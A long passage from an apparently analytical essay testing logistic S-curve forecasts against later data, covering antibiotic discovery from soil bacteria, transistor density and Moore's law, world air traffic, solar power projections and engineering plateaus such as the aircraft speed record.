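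Screeners noticed this early. By 1958 companies were already investing in ways to weed out known compounds, according to Parkhill and Johnson, who compare the search to collecting coupons. A collector who draws at random from a fixed set gets mostly new coupons at first and mostly duplicates later. If there are k equally common coupons and the collector draws n a year, the expected number of different coupons after t years is roughly

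D(t) = k(1 − exp(−nt/k))

Parkhill and Johnson fitted a coupon-collector model to Stennett and colleagues' dates, with a delay of about 28 years before collecting starts. The number of draws per year is constant, so the model reaches a plateau without any fall in effort, whereas Watve and colleagues' model reaches one largely because effort falls. The two fits use different counts, but each reproduces a plateau using an assumption about effort that was not based on measurements.

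Soil screening could have stopped being worthwhile even if most compounds remain undiscovered. Parkhill and Johnson say that finding one new class of natural product would now require screening about ten million new species of soil bacteria. In *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, Lewis (2013) likewise says that the approach became impractical because new classes were so hard to spot among the known compounds. Companies have to pay for every strain they test, so even a large stock of undiscovered compounds is of little value to them if those compounds are very rare.

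In the late 1990s, after scientists sequenced the first complete bacterial genome in 1995, several firms, including GlaxoSmithKline, returned to antibiotics with a different method. They hoped to identify proteins that bacteria need to survive and then test large libraries of chemicals against them. *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007) reports that GlaxoSmithKline evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 large screening campaigns over seven years. These produced five leads, meaning compounds promising enough to develop further. Vallance (2014) compares this success rate of 7% with an industry average of about 80% across all types of drug. Pfizer had a similar success rate to GlaxoSmithKline, with four leads from 62 campaigns.

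This episode is evidence that falling effort alone does not explain the missing classes, because these companies had increased their effort and still found almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about *Streptomyces*, because the companies mostly screened synthetic chemicals. Many of those chemicals blocked the target protein in a test tube but could not get into a living bacterium. Natural antibiotics evolved to get into bacteria, which is probably one reason soil screening had worked so well.

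### Why companies left

Antibiotics are also a poor investment. Patients take them for days or weeks, while someone with high blood pressure may take a drug for decades. Prices are low, and doctors hold back the newest antibiotics to slow the spread of resistance, so an excellent new drug may sell very little. Ribeiro da Cunha, Fonseca and Calado (2019) estimate in *Antibiotic Discovery* that bringing one molecule to market costs about $200 million, with lower returns than other drugs. More than 25 companies have abandoned antibiotic research since the 1980s, according to *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance*.

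Depletion and withdrawal are hard to separate because each encourages the other. A company compares what a drug will earn with what it costs to find, and every rediscovery of streptothricin adds to the cost. Companies might have tolerated many more duplicates if antibiotics had earned as much as heart drugs, and low prices might have driven fewer of them away if new classes had remained easy to find.

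The steep part of the curve was also partly due to unusual effort. *What was the Golden Age of Antibiotics* (Dattani, 2024) describes how the American government funded penicillin during the Second World War, organised a worldwide search for a better strain of the mould, coordinated trials and lifted patent restrictions. Companies then applied what they had learned to other antibiotics. Even the golden age is therefore a poor guide to how fast discoveries come when effort is constant.

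### Watve's forecast after 25 years

In 2001, Watve and colleagues forecast that *Streptomyces* screening would practically end before 2020 if its decline continued. They expected discoveries to continue at a fairly steady rate for several decades if screening stayed at its 1995 level.

Researchers kept looking for new compounds. *Recently Discovered Secondary Metabolites from Streptomyces Species* (Lacey and Rutledge, 2022) counts 32 papers from 2020 that together reported 74 new compounds. The number of such papers had been fairly steady for five years. Lacey and Rutledge credit new methods, especially genome mining, in which researchers look for the genes that make a compound before trying to produce it.

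Other databases contain many more compounds. *StreptomeDB 4.0* (Feng, Qaseem and colleagues, 2024) covers four more years of papers and adds 2,028 *Streptomyces* compounds, or about 500 a year. That is nearly seven times Lacey and Rutledge's figure for 2020, probably in large part because the two groups searched differently. Neither figure is comparable with the old peak of 70 to 100 a year, because both include compounds with no effect on microbes.

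For bacteria in general, discovery looks flat rather than declining. *The Natural Products Atlas 2.0*, another database, shows about 540 new bacterial compounds a year from 2011 to 2020. Linington (2025) reports in *An Assessment of Chemical Diversity in Microbial Natural Products* that the share of each year's microbial compounds that don't closely resemble any other known compound has stayed at about 20% since the 1970s. He also thinks chemists have now found many of the common classes. This pattern is roughly what Watve and colleagues' model predicts for steady effort after the easy finds are gone.

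The forecast that screening would end was therefore wrong, though it was conditional, and Watve and colleagues had said that people could prevent that outcome. The steady-effort forecast looks better, but it hasn't been cleanly tested, because nobody has measured effort consistently over time and the methods changed. The clearest failure was any S-curve that treated the slump of the 1990s as the approach to a final total, because the number of known compounds kept growing, even though the number of classes in use barely changed.

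### AI as a new search method

A better search method can find more antibiotics even if the number left to discover stays the same. According to *Resistance‐guided isolation and characterization of antibiotic‐producing bacteria from river sediments*, a conventional search must screen about 150,000 actinomycete strains to find one that makes a glycopeptide, the class of antibiotic that includes vancomycin. If researchers first select strains that resist glycopeptides, as the producers must, they need to screen only about ten. But this method mostly finds relatives of known drugs, so it could speed up the discovery of compounds without adding a new class.

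AI may help more, because it can search molecules that soil screens would never find. Researchers train a model on thousands of compounds already tested against a bacterium, then use it to pick candidates from billions of others. The American Society for Microbiology's *Harnessing AI to Revolutionize Antibiotic Discovery* (2025) describes two groups doing this. One, César de la Fuente's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, looks for short protein fragments with antibiotic properties in living and extinct species. Several fragments from mammoths and other extinct animals worked against infections in mice, generally about as well as the existing antibiotic polymyxin B.

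Jonathan Stokes's group at McMaster University designs molecules that may never have existed. Early design models often generated molecules that chemists could not make, so the group built one that assembles standard chemical building blocks using known reactions. These allow 46 billion possible combinations. In laboratory tests, some of the model's designs killed *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of drug-resistant hospital infections.

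AI has clearly restarted the supply of candidates, but it is too early to say whether it will make the number of classes in use grow again. If a class discovered in 2025 takes as long to reach patients as the eight most recent ones did, it will arrive around 2035. A flat curve today is therefore weak evidence against the new methods. The number of drugs in trials also lags discovery. *False Novelty in Antibacterial Natural-Product Discovery* (Al-Hamoud, 2026) cites World Health Organization figures showing that antibacterial agents in clinical development fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025, and that only 15 of the 90 were innovative. Most of those projects probably began before the recent AI work.

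Cheaper discovery also does little to change the economics of trials and sales. Both de la Fuente and Stokes expect that governments and philanthropists will have to pay for development. Britain has piloted one possible solution, in which the health service pays an annual fee for access to an antibiotic, no matter how little doctors use it. Without a payment like this, AI could produce thousands of good candidates while the number of classes in use barely changes.

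## Transistor density: one trend or six S-curves

Railway length and the number of antibiotic classes both levelled off, and the plateaus are easy to see on a chart. Computer chips are a harder case because they improved roughly exponentially for half a century, and a series of S-curves can look much like an exponential.

The best-known measure of this improvement is the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on one chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, and the prediction became known as Moore's law. People often quote 18 months instead, but according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributed that figure to his Intel colleague Dave House, who was describing computer performance. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) describes the law as an observation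 that became a target for the industry, not a law of nature.

A chip can hold more transistors because the transistors are smaller or because the chip is bigger. *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found that the area of leading chips had doubled about every eight years, so growth in transistors per chip overstates how fast transistors shrank. The paper therefore uses transistors per square millimetre. Its data cover only the densest product of each year from 1959 to 2013, drawn from Intel and from Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore worked in 1965. Intel stopped publishing the necessary figures in 2014.

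### Three fits to the same chips

Burg and Ausubel fitted three models to the logarithm of density.

| Model | Fitted pattern | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Two exponentials | Doubling every 17 months until the early 1970s, then every 33 months | −26 |
| Two logistics | Midpoints in 1979 and 2008, each with a rise time of 9.5 years | −40 |
| Six logistics | Midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008, with rise times of 5 to 9.5 years | −46 |

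The logistic models add their curves together, so each wave of growth starts from roughly the ceiling of the one before. In the six-wave version, density typically rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly changed for at least three years. The exponential model was obviously flawed because every point since 1999 lay above the fitted line.

The last column is the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

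AICc = 2k − 2 ln L + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit, k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of data points. The last term corrects for small samples. Lower scores are better, and the data support a model exp(d/2) times as strongly as one that scores d higher. By this measure, the data support the two logistics about 1,100 times as strongly as the exponentials, and the six logistics about 20 times as strongly as the two.

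However, six logistics have 18 parameters, and one chip per year gives at most 55 points for estimating them. With 55 points, the AICc penalty is 55 for 18 parameters and about 14 for the six parameters of two logistics. With 30 points, the penalty for 18 parameters would be 98. The article does not state how many points Burg and Ausubel used or how they counted parameters, so it is hard to check whether a lead of 6 is meaningful.

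Burg and Ausubel's method of finding the waves is a bigger problem. An algorithm searched the data for steep rises followed by at least four nearly flat years, and they then fitted logistics to the waves it picked out. Such a search would probably find some waves even in a noisy exponential, and AICc includes no penalty for searching. They argue that estimating the timing of the waves directly from the data reduces overfitting, but this uses the same data both to find the waves and to fit them.

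Some of the flat stretches may reflect product schedules. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) describes how the industry introduced a new manufacturing generation about every three years until the mid-1990s, roughly doubling density each time. The densest chip of the year would barely change between generations, so the data would have steps even if the underlying technology improved steadily. Product schedules cannot explain the whole pattern, because a tenfold rise takes more than three doublings.

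Some of the printed ceilings, which the article gives as base-10 logarithms, also lie outside their own confidence intervals. In the two-logistic fit, the first ceiling is 3.0, but its interval is 3.45 to 3.50. In the six-wave fit, the fifth ceiling is 5.83 with an interval of 5.7 to 5.8, and the sixth is 9.95 with an interval of 6.9 to 7.0. The last is presumably a misprint for 6.95, since 9.95 would mean almost nine billion transistors per square millimetre. The intervals are probably more reliable than the estimates, because the intervals for the first and last of these three ceilings agree across the two fits.

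### Later chips passed the ceiling

The later of the two logistic curves levels off at 10 million transistors per square millimetre, with a confidence interval of about 9.1 to 10.7 million. By 2013 the curve had reached 91% of that ceiling, so by Debecker and Modis's rule the true ceiling should have been at most about 12 million.

Chips made since 2020 provide a test. AnandTech's *The Intel Lakefield Deep Dive* covers an Intel laptop processor, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Zen 5 chips pack in 8.315 billion transistors per compute die* covers two AMD processors. The figures for Apple's A14 phone chip also come from Tom's Hardware. For the AI chips, the A100 figures come from NVIDIA and the H100 figures from Wccftech. NVIDIA gives a transistor count for its 2026 Rubin chip but no area. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each of Rubin's two dies, or pieces of silicon,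 at around 800 square millimetres.

| Chip | Year | Type | Transistors (billions) | Area (mm²) | Millions per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Lakefield, main die | 2020 | Laptop processor | 4.05 | 82 | 49 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | AI chip | 54.2 | 826 | 66 |
| Apple A14 | 2020 | Phone chip | 11.8 | 88 | 134 |
| AMD Zen 4 die | 2022 | Desktop processor | 6.5 | 71 | 92 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | AI chip | 80 | 814 | 98 |
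| AMD Zen 5 die | 2024 | Desktop processor | 8.3 | 70.6 | 118 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | AI chip | 336 | about 1,600 | about 210 |

Every chip in the table is well above the ceiling, and Rubin's density is about 21 times the ceiling. Some of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of chip. In 2020, the phone chip was 2.7 times as dense as the laptop processor. Lakefield is the closest match to the original data, since Intel designed and made it. Intel moved some components that would normally share the main die onto a second one, which may have raised the main die's density. But Lakefield's density is about five times the ceiling, and this design choice seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

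In 2021, when Lakefield was already on sale, Burg and Ausubel wrote that unofficial estimates for chips made after 2013 seemed to support their model.

A simple exponential would have done much better. The two-logistic curve puts density at about 9 million in 2013. If density had doubled every 33 months from there, as in the later of the two fitted exponentials, it would have reached 53 million in 2020 and about 240 million in 2026. Lakefield had 49 million and Rubin has roughly 210 million. This test slightly favors the exponential, because the fitted version ran too low after 1999 and the calculation restarts it from the right level. Rubin is also a different type of chip from those in the original data. Still, the model with the worst AICc gave the best forecast. AICc compares how well models describe the years in the data, so it can't show whether the pattern will continue.

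Progress per manufacturing generation has nevertheless slowed. heise online reported in January 2026 that TSMC, which makes chips for NVIDIA and AMD, gets almost 30% more density from its 3-nanometre generation than from its 5-nanometre one, and another 15% from its 2-nanometre generation. Together, these gains raise density by about 50%, whereas two generations used to quadruple it. In *Meteor Lake Die Shot and Architecture Analysis*, Patel (2022) compared a real Intel chip with its predecessor and found that a process meant to double density had cut area by about 40%, which raises density by only about two-thirds.

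Cerebras makes AI chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, and their area has never changed, which allows an unusually clean comparison of transistor density across generations. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* gives densities of 26 million transistors per square millimetre for the 2019 chip and 56 million for the 2021 one. The third generation, described in Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*, has 4 trillion transistors, or 87 million per square millimetre. Density rose 2.2-fold from the first generation to the second and 1.5-fold from the second to the third. It is still rising, and we can't tell from these numbers where it will stop.

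### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Burg and Ausubel wrote that the next wave of miniaturisation was due, and suggested that demand for AI might be large enough to pay for it. An idealised case shows why successive S-curves can produce steady growth for a long time.

Suppose that each wave has a ceiling g times as high as the last, and that each midpoint comes T years after the last. Adding up an endless series of such waves gives

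x(t) = Σ gⁱK / (1 + exp(−r(t − iT)))

where i numbers the waves. Moving T years into the future replaces each wave with one of the same shape that is g times as high, so x(t + T) = g·x(t). The total therefore grows g-fold every T years, at an average rate of ln(g)/T, with a ripple for each wave. For the sum to be finite, r has to be larger than ln(g)/T, which means that each wave must rise faster than the overall trend. If g is 10 and T is nine years, which are roughly the typical values in the six-wave fit, density doubles about every 33 months. That is the same as the doubling time of the later exponential.

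The long-run growth rate therefore depends on how much better each new technique is and how soon it arrives. Fitting a logistic to the current wave estimates that wave's ceiling, midpoint and growth rate, but not how much better the next technique will be or when it will arrive. Even a perfect fit only shows where growth will stop if nobody finds another technique.

The next wave may already be in the data but too small to notice. In the two-logistic fit, the later curve contributed about 15 transistors per square millimetre in 1979, while the earlier one contributed around 1,500. An analyst at the time could not have distinguished that 1% contribution from noise, yet the later curve eventually raised density more than 3,000-fold.

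It must be very hard to predict the date of the next wave from a technique still in the laboratory, because even past waves are hard to match to techniques. Burg and Ausubel link their waves to techniques such as the planar transistor of 1959, the silicon gate of about 1971 and deep-ultraviolet lithography, which printed finer patterns on chips in the 1990s. Some of the matches are loose. For example, they pair the fifth wave with Intel's 80486 processor, released in 1989, but their own fit puts the start of that wave's main rise at about 1996.

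Burg and Ausubel also extrapolated the sequence of waves by fitting another S-curve to the six inflection points. The fit implied that density might finally saturate after one or possibly two more waves. They rightly call this step speculative, because six points provide little check on a curve with three parameters, and those points depend on the algorithm that chose the waves. Physical limits don't help here, because the estimates Burg and Ausubel cite put them many orders of magnitude beyond current chips.

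### Clock speed, chip area and cost

Other measures of the same technology flattened at different times, or have not flattened at all. Smaller transistors once switched faster and used less power, so each generation of chips had a higher clock speed (the rate at which a processor carries out its basic steps). Flamm shows that these increases stopped around 2003 or 2004, because faster chips produced more heat than affordable cooling could remove. For years afterwards, Intel's fastest chips ran at about 4 gigahertz. IBM reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 using advanced cooling, but its next processors were slower.

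Of the measures here, clock speed comes closest to an ordinary S-curve, and its plateau has a known physical cause. Density kept rising after clock speed leveled off, because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors. They used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

Programs kept getting faster, but at a slower rate. On a standard set of integer arithmetic tests, Intel's desktop processors improved by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% from 2000 to 2004, and 17% from 2005 to 2016. Extra cores help only if programmers can divide a task into parts that run at the same time, and many tasks are hard to divide this way. Heat also became a problem again, since a chip with many cores may not be able to run all of them at full speed.

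Chip area has its own limit. NVIDIA describes Rubin's dies as "reticle limited", meaning they are as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Its biggest dies have stayed between about 800 and 830 square millimetres since 2017. NVIDIA got around the limit by joining two dies in one package, and Cerebras by using the whole wafer. Intel has set a goal of a trillion transistors on a package, a measure that can keep growing even if density stalls. Moore was counting transistors on a single chip, so anyone who extends his law to packages should say so.

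The economic case for Moore's law depends on cost per transistor, which is the cost of processing each unit area of silicon multiplied by the area of each transistor. If processing costs stay constant and transistor area halves every three years, cost per transistor falls by 21% a year. If area halves every two years, as it roughly did from the mid-1990s, cost falls by almost 30% a year.

Whether costs kept falling this fast after about 2012 is disputed. NVIDIA, AMD and other companies that pay outside factories to make their chips complained that cost per transistor had stopped falling or had risen. An executive at Samsung, which runs such factories, agreed that it had risen in a recent generation. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has described cost per transistor as "flat-lining". Intel claimed that its own costs were falling faster than before, but its figures were inconsistent.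 In 2012 it told investors that cost per transistor had fallen by 89% between its 90-nanometre and 22-nanometre generations, but its 2015 figures for the same generations imply a fall of 74%.

Flamm thinks an important reason for the revision was that Intel had switched to a theoretical measure of density, based on the smallest possible layout of standard circuits. Real chips are less dense because they need room for wiring. A theoretical series would therefore be a poor continuation of Burg and Ausubel's data, which came from actual transistor counts and areas.

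Price data are also inconclusive. Flamm estimated that quality-adjusted prices of Intel desktop processors fell by only about 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014, compared with around 50% a year at the start of the century. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel instead found declines of about 40% a year both before and after 2008. They argued that from 2006 Intel kept its list prices steady while giving secret discounts on older chips, so they used only the prices of recently introduced models. Flamm checked this against retail prices for 163 processors and found that the relationship between retail and list prices did not change after 2006. This is good evidence against the discount theory, though it does not rule out private discounts for large computer makers.

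Both sides may be right about their own costs. Each chip design needs a set of masks, the templates used to print its patterns. A set cost around $500,000 in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million for the generation introduced in 2014. Intel could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of processors, but a company with a less popular chip could not. A cost curve could therefore flatten for small buyers several years before it did for Intel.

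### The research behind the trend

All these curves plot progress against time rather than against the research that shrank the transistors. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures that research. It adds up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, and divides it by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

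"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the percentage growth in transistors per chip divided by the number of researchers. It treats growth as a constant 35% a year, so the 18-fold rise in researchers from 1971 to 2014 means productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. Other ways of counting relevant research across the industry give factors from 8 to 26. The factor for Intel alone is 347, which is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. If Moore's law slowed before 2014, productivity fell by more than the paper estimates.

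This does not mean that each researcher added fewer transistors, because going from one million transistors to two million counts as the same achievement as going from one thousand to two thousand. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. Suppose that productivity falls only because earlier progress has used up the easier improvements. The growth rate is then proportional to Sx^(−b), where S is research effort, x is the number of transistors per chip and b measures how quickly progress gets harder. Effort grew by about 6.7% a year while x grew by 35%, and growth stayed constant, so b must be about 0.067/0.35, or 0.19. Holding S fixed and solving for x gives

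x(t)/x(0) = (1 + 0.067t)^5.2

After 43 years, the number of transistors per chip would have risen a little over a thousandfold instead of about three-millionfold. Annual growth would have fallen from 35% to 9%. On a log axis the curve steadily flattens, as a logistic does. But it has no ceiling, so a forecaster who fitted a logistic to it would estimate a limit that did not exist.

The estimate covers only research, leaving out factors such as the cost of factories, and it assumes that the same simple relationship held for four decades. But it shows how much a straight line on a Moore's law chart can depend on growing inputs. Extending that line to 2040 assumes that research effort will keep multiplying. A logistic extrapolation assumes instead that the slowdown in growth depends only on how close density is to its ceiling.

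Data on research effort would be particularly useful after 2014, when the gap between Intel's manufacturing generations grew from two years to about four. Falling effort helped slow antibiotic discovery. Chip research could have lost effort too, because several companies, including AMD and IBM, have stopped making their own chips, but the remaining manufacturers may have increased their research enough to compensate. Bloom and colleagues' series ends in 2014, so it can't show whether the later slowdown came from harder problems or from slower growth in research.

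## Air travel, solar power and speed records: which ceilings held

Burg and Ausubel's ceiling for transistor density failed within about ten years. An older forecast, for world air travel, can be checked over almost forty years. In *Transportation and Energy Systems in the U.S.*, Nakicenovic (1987) of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) fitted a logistic to world air traffic and put its midpoint at about 1977. He expected traffic to level off after 2000 at about 40% above its level when he wrote.

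Airlines measure traffic in passenger-kilometres (one passenger flown one kilometre). Australian Aviation's *1987 A Boom Year for Air Transport* gives a total of 1.6 trillion for 1987, about 10% more than in 1986. The forecast ceiling was therefore between 2.0 and 2.2 trillion, depending on which year the forecast started from.

Traffic reached 3.0 trillion passenger-kilometres in 2000, according to UN News' *World airline passenger traffic expected to continue expanding, says UN agency* (2005). ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counted 8.7 trillion for 2019 in its *Presentation of 2020 Air Transport Statistical Results* and has a preliminary figure of 9.1 trillion for 2024. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports growth of 5.3% in 2025, which would bring the total to about 9.6 trillion, more than four times the forecast ceiling. Even in 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic by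 two-thirds, it was a third above the top of the forecast range.

Grübler and Nakićenović (1991), in *Evolution of Transport Systems*, repeated the exercise with a midpoint in 1982 and a ceiling of 2.5 trillion passenger-kilometres. The middle column shows the path their parameters imply.

| Year | 1991 logistic (trillion passenger-km) | Actual (trillion passenger-km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
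| 2000 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 2019 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| 2020 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.5 | about 9.6 |

By 1987 traffic had covered about two-thirds of this curve, so by Debecker and Modis's rule the true ceiling should have been no higher than about 3.0 trillion. Traffic reached that level in 2000 and then tripled. Grübler and Nakićenović also fitted a curve to all air traffic, including freight and mail, and gave a 90% probability that its ceiling lay between 243 and 335 billion tonne-kilometres. ICAO counted 1,052 billion tonne-kilometres in 2019.

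Boeing's simpler forecast was that passenger traffic would grow by 5.3% a year from 1986 to 2000, close to the 5.4% or so implied by the totals above. The match is a little lucky, since Boeing left out the Soviet Union and the totals include it. Grübler and Nakićenović plotted Boeing's forecast next to their own and attributed the gap between the two partly to Boeing's apparent reliance on a linear trend.

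### Why air traffic passed its ceiling

The logistic fitted well in the 1980s because growth had slowed. Traffic grew by 14% a year between 1950 and 1970, according to *World Air Travel Demand, 1950-1980*, and by about 7.5% a year from 1970 to 1987. In a logistic, growth keeps slowing towards zero, and on the 1991 curve it is only about 1% a year by 2000. Actual traffic settled into a slower exponential, growing by about 5% a year from 1987 to 2000 and by almost 6% a year from 2000 to 2019.

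Besides the curve, Grübler and Nakićenović expected a plateau because airliner productivity, which they measured as number of passengers multiplied by speed, had risen only slightly since the Boeing 747. It had grown from about 7,400 passenger-kilometres an hour for the DC-3 of 1935 to about 500,000 for the 747 of 1969. Once productivity stopped rising, they argued, traffic could grow only if airlines bought many more aircraft or a new technology arrived.

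They were largely right about productivity. Their fitted ceiling was an aircraft carrying 1,200 passengers at ordinary jet speeds, and nobody has built one. Regulators certified the Airbus A380, the largest airliner since the 747, for 853 passengers, and airlines have usually installed far fewer seats. But airlines bought many more aircraft. The world fleet was almost 10,000 in the 1980s, and *Enhancing Flight Connectivity via Synchronization of Arrivals and Departures in Hub Airports* gives a figure of 29,697 for 2019. The two counts may not cover the same types of aircraft, but the fleet seems to have roughly tripled while traffic rose more than fivefold. Fuller planes explain part of the difference, since passengers filled 67% of seats in 1987 and 83.6% in 2025.

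The failed assumption was therefore about the supply of inputs, in this case aircraft. A limit on what one aircraft can do does not limit total traffic if airlines can keep adding more.

Demand for air travel also had no fixed limit. People can start flying, fly more often or fly further, and all three become easier as incomes rise and fares fall. ICAO reports that traffic grew by 5.0% a year from 1995 while the world economy grew by 2.8%. It lists market liberalisation and low-cost airlines among the influences. By 2017 low-cost airlines carried about 30% of passengers, according to Scoop's *A record 4.1 billion passengers took to the skies in 2017* (2018).

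Grübler and Nakićenović lacked good regional data, so they assumed that growth rates would not differ much between broad regions. China was already an exception. *Analysis of development and evolution rules of civil aviation in China* reports that Chinese air transport grew by over 19% a year from 1978 to 1997, compared with 6% elsewhere. By 2025, flights within China made up 11.3% of world traffic, or about 1.1 trillion passenger-kilometres, which is around half of the 1987 ceiling for the whole world.

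Some older markets may be close to a plateau. North American airlines' traffic grew 0.4% in 2025, and traffic within the United States fell 0.6%. One year is weak evidence of a plateau. A world total can also keep rising after its first big market has flattened.

Forecasters still expect growth in world air travel to slow. ITTN's *Global Air Travel Demand to More than Double by 2050, IATA Estimates* reports a central projection of 3.1% a year. In the scenarios in *Evaluating the climate impact of aviation emission scenarios towards the Paris agreement*, growth falls to 1.2% a year by 2050 and 0.8% by 2100, without reaching a ceiling. Supply problems could also slow growth in the next few years. Late deliveries of aircraft and engines were airlines' biggest problem in 2025, according to IATA, and its *Annual Review 2026* describes an oil price shock that year.

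### Solar projections that kept flattening

Official projections of solar power were repeatedly wrong in a similar way. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares solar projections in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* with actual installations. In edition after edition, projected annual additions level off or dip soon after publication, while actual additions kept growing.

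A projection in which annual additions stop growing now resembles a logistic fit with its midpoint at today's date. However, the agency's main scenarios work out what would follow from policies that governments have adopted or announced. They are not logistic fits, and they are not meant as predictions. This is a fair defence of any single edition, but it is less convincing for a long run of editions that all erred in the same direction, because by then the agency could have allowed for governments continuing to add policies and solar panels continuing to get cheaper.

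Errors of this kind compound quickly. If additions grow by 26% a year, doubling every three years, a forecaster who holds them at this year's level will predict less than a quarter of what people install over the next ten years.

Total solar capacity would keep rising in a straight line if annual additions stayed flat, so flat additions would not imply a ceiling. People can also buy more solar panels, just as they can buy more aircraft. The number installed each year depends on factories, prices, policy and grid connections, all of which changed while forecasters kept projecting flat additions.

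*Astral Codex Ten* picked the solar projections for its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", so they are weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail. To judge that, we also need cases where progress did stop.

### Plateaus in engineering

Progress on a particular technology stops fairly often. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looks at eleven series of engineering data and finds 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. Jeffrey Heninger, its main author, did no statistical analysis and judged the breaks by eye. Two of the 18 plateaus, both in particle accelerator energy, were slowdowns rather than complete stops.

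The efficiency of steam power plants looks at first like a clear case of a physical limit. Average efficiency rose for most of the period from 1920 to 1960, then stayed flat until the data end in 1970. Thermodynamics does set a maximum for any heat engine:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

Both temperatures are in kelvin. With steam at 540°C and cooling water at 30°C, the maximum is 63%. American steam plants of the time turned only about a third of their heat into electricity on average, so they had stopped improving well short of the limit. Hotter steam would have raised the limit, but it requires metals that stay strong at higher temperatures, and these cost more, so the plateau was partly physical and partly economic.

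Demand seems to matter more for farm tractors. Their average fuel efficiency stopped improving in 1940, and the data run for another 30 years. AI Impacts suggests that falling fuel prices could remove the incentive to make tractors more efficient. It also notes that several of the series plateau during the Second World War, when research priorities changed sharply. Someone fitting a curve in 1945 might have mistaken a wartime shift in research for a technical limit.

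The record for the highest altitude reached by a person is an even better example of lost demand. It was set in 1970, during the Apollo programme, and still stood in 2023. Going further than the Moon was physically possible, but governments stopped paying even for trips to the Moon.

At least 13 of the 18 plateaus ended within the period covered by the data. The record height for a structure, for example, stayed the same for 46 years from 1963 and then rose again. A forecaster in 2000 would have had 37 years of flat data to support a ceiling that lasted only nine more years. Lasers raised the record for the brightest artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in the 16 years before progress stopped in 1976. Progress resumed 19 years later.

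These averages are a poor guide to how often technologies stall in general. AI Impacts took three of its series from a 1981 book by Devendra Sahal and the other eight from its own earlier project on discontinuous progress. Because that project looked for sudden jumps, it probably found more technologies that improve in bursts, with long gaps between them. All eight of those series also track records, which stay flat until someone beats them, even if ordinary buildings or bridges are getting better or cheaper. On the other hand, some plateaus were still going when the data ended, so they lasted longer than the figures used in the averages.

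### The aircraft speed record

The aircraft speed record stopped rising because one kind of engine reached its limit and there was no longer demand for anything faster. *Astral Codex Ten* describes three or four generations of technology, starting with propellers and then turbojets, each of which improved until a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h with the SR-71, an American spy plane whose 1976 record still stands.

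*Astral Codex Ten* treats this speed as the fundamental limit of the engine. The American X-15, also a piloted aircraft, had already flown at over 7,200 km/h in 1967, but it used a rocket engine and took off attached to a bomber, so it belongs in a different category. The ceiling in the chart therefore depends on which aircraft the record-keepers count and on how fast people wanted to fly.

The economic limit on speed is clearer in passenger aircraft. Concorde flew about twice as fast as a 747, but according to Grübler and Nakićenović, it carried only 100 passengers and would have needed about 250 to match the 747's hourly productivity. Airlines gained more from larger aircraft than from faster ones. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

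According to *Astral Codex Ten*, a smart engineer could have worked out the engine's limit, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step. This is easier to say now than it was at the time. In 1987 Nakicenovic thought that a supersonic airliner with 300 to 400 seats, or a hypersonic one with 200 to 250, might be a good strategy for the first years of the next century. In 1991 he and Grübler suggested that such aircraft could start a new phase of growth in air travel after the existing one saturated. Airliners have not become faster, but traffic has kept growing. Nakicenovic and Grübler knew the engineering and the history very well, but they could not predict from either what airlines would buy.

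### One S-curve or many steps

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve more directly in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). Managers often learn that a technology's performance follows a single S-curve, and that a newer technology starts below the old one, then overtakes it and stays ahead. Sood and Tellis thought this belief rested on scattered evidence and partly circular definitions, so they collected data on 14 technologies from four industries.

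They found that performance usually improved in irregular steps, with long flat periods followed by sharp jumps. Rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once and sometimes never did. A company that switched to a rival technology when its own stopped improving could therefore have left just before the next jump.

This is harder for forecasters to handle than a series of curves in which each plateau ends when a new technique arrives. Sood and Tellis defined a technology by the scientific principle it relies on, so the jumps took place within a single technology, and a flat stretch was not good evidence that the principle had reached its limit. Some of the steps may only reflect when products were launched, as may be the case for Intel's chips, but a forecaster who fits a logistic to the latest step would still mistake the pause after it for a ceiling.

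## AI users and benchmark scores: measures with a built-in ceiling

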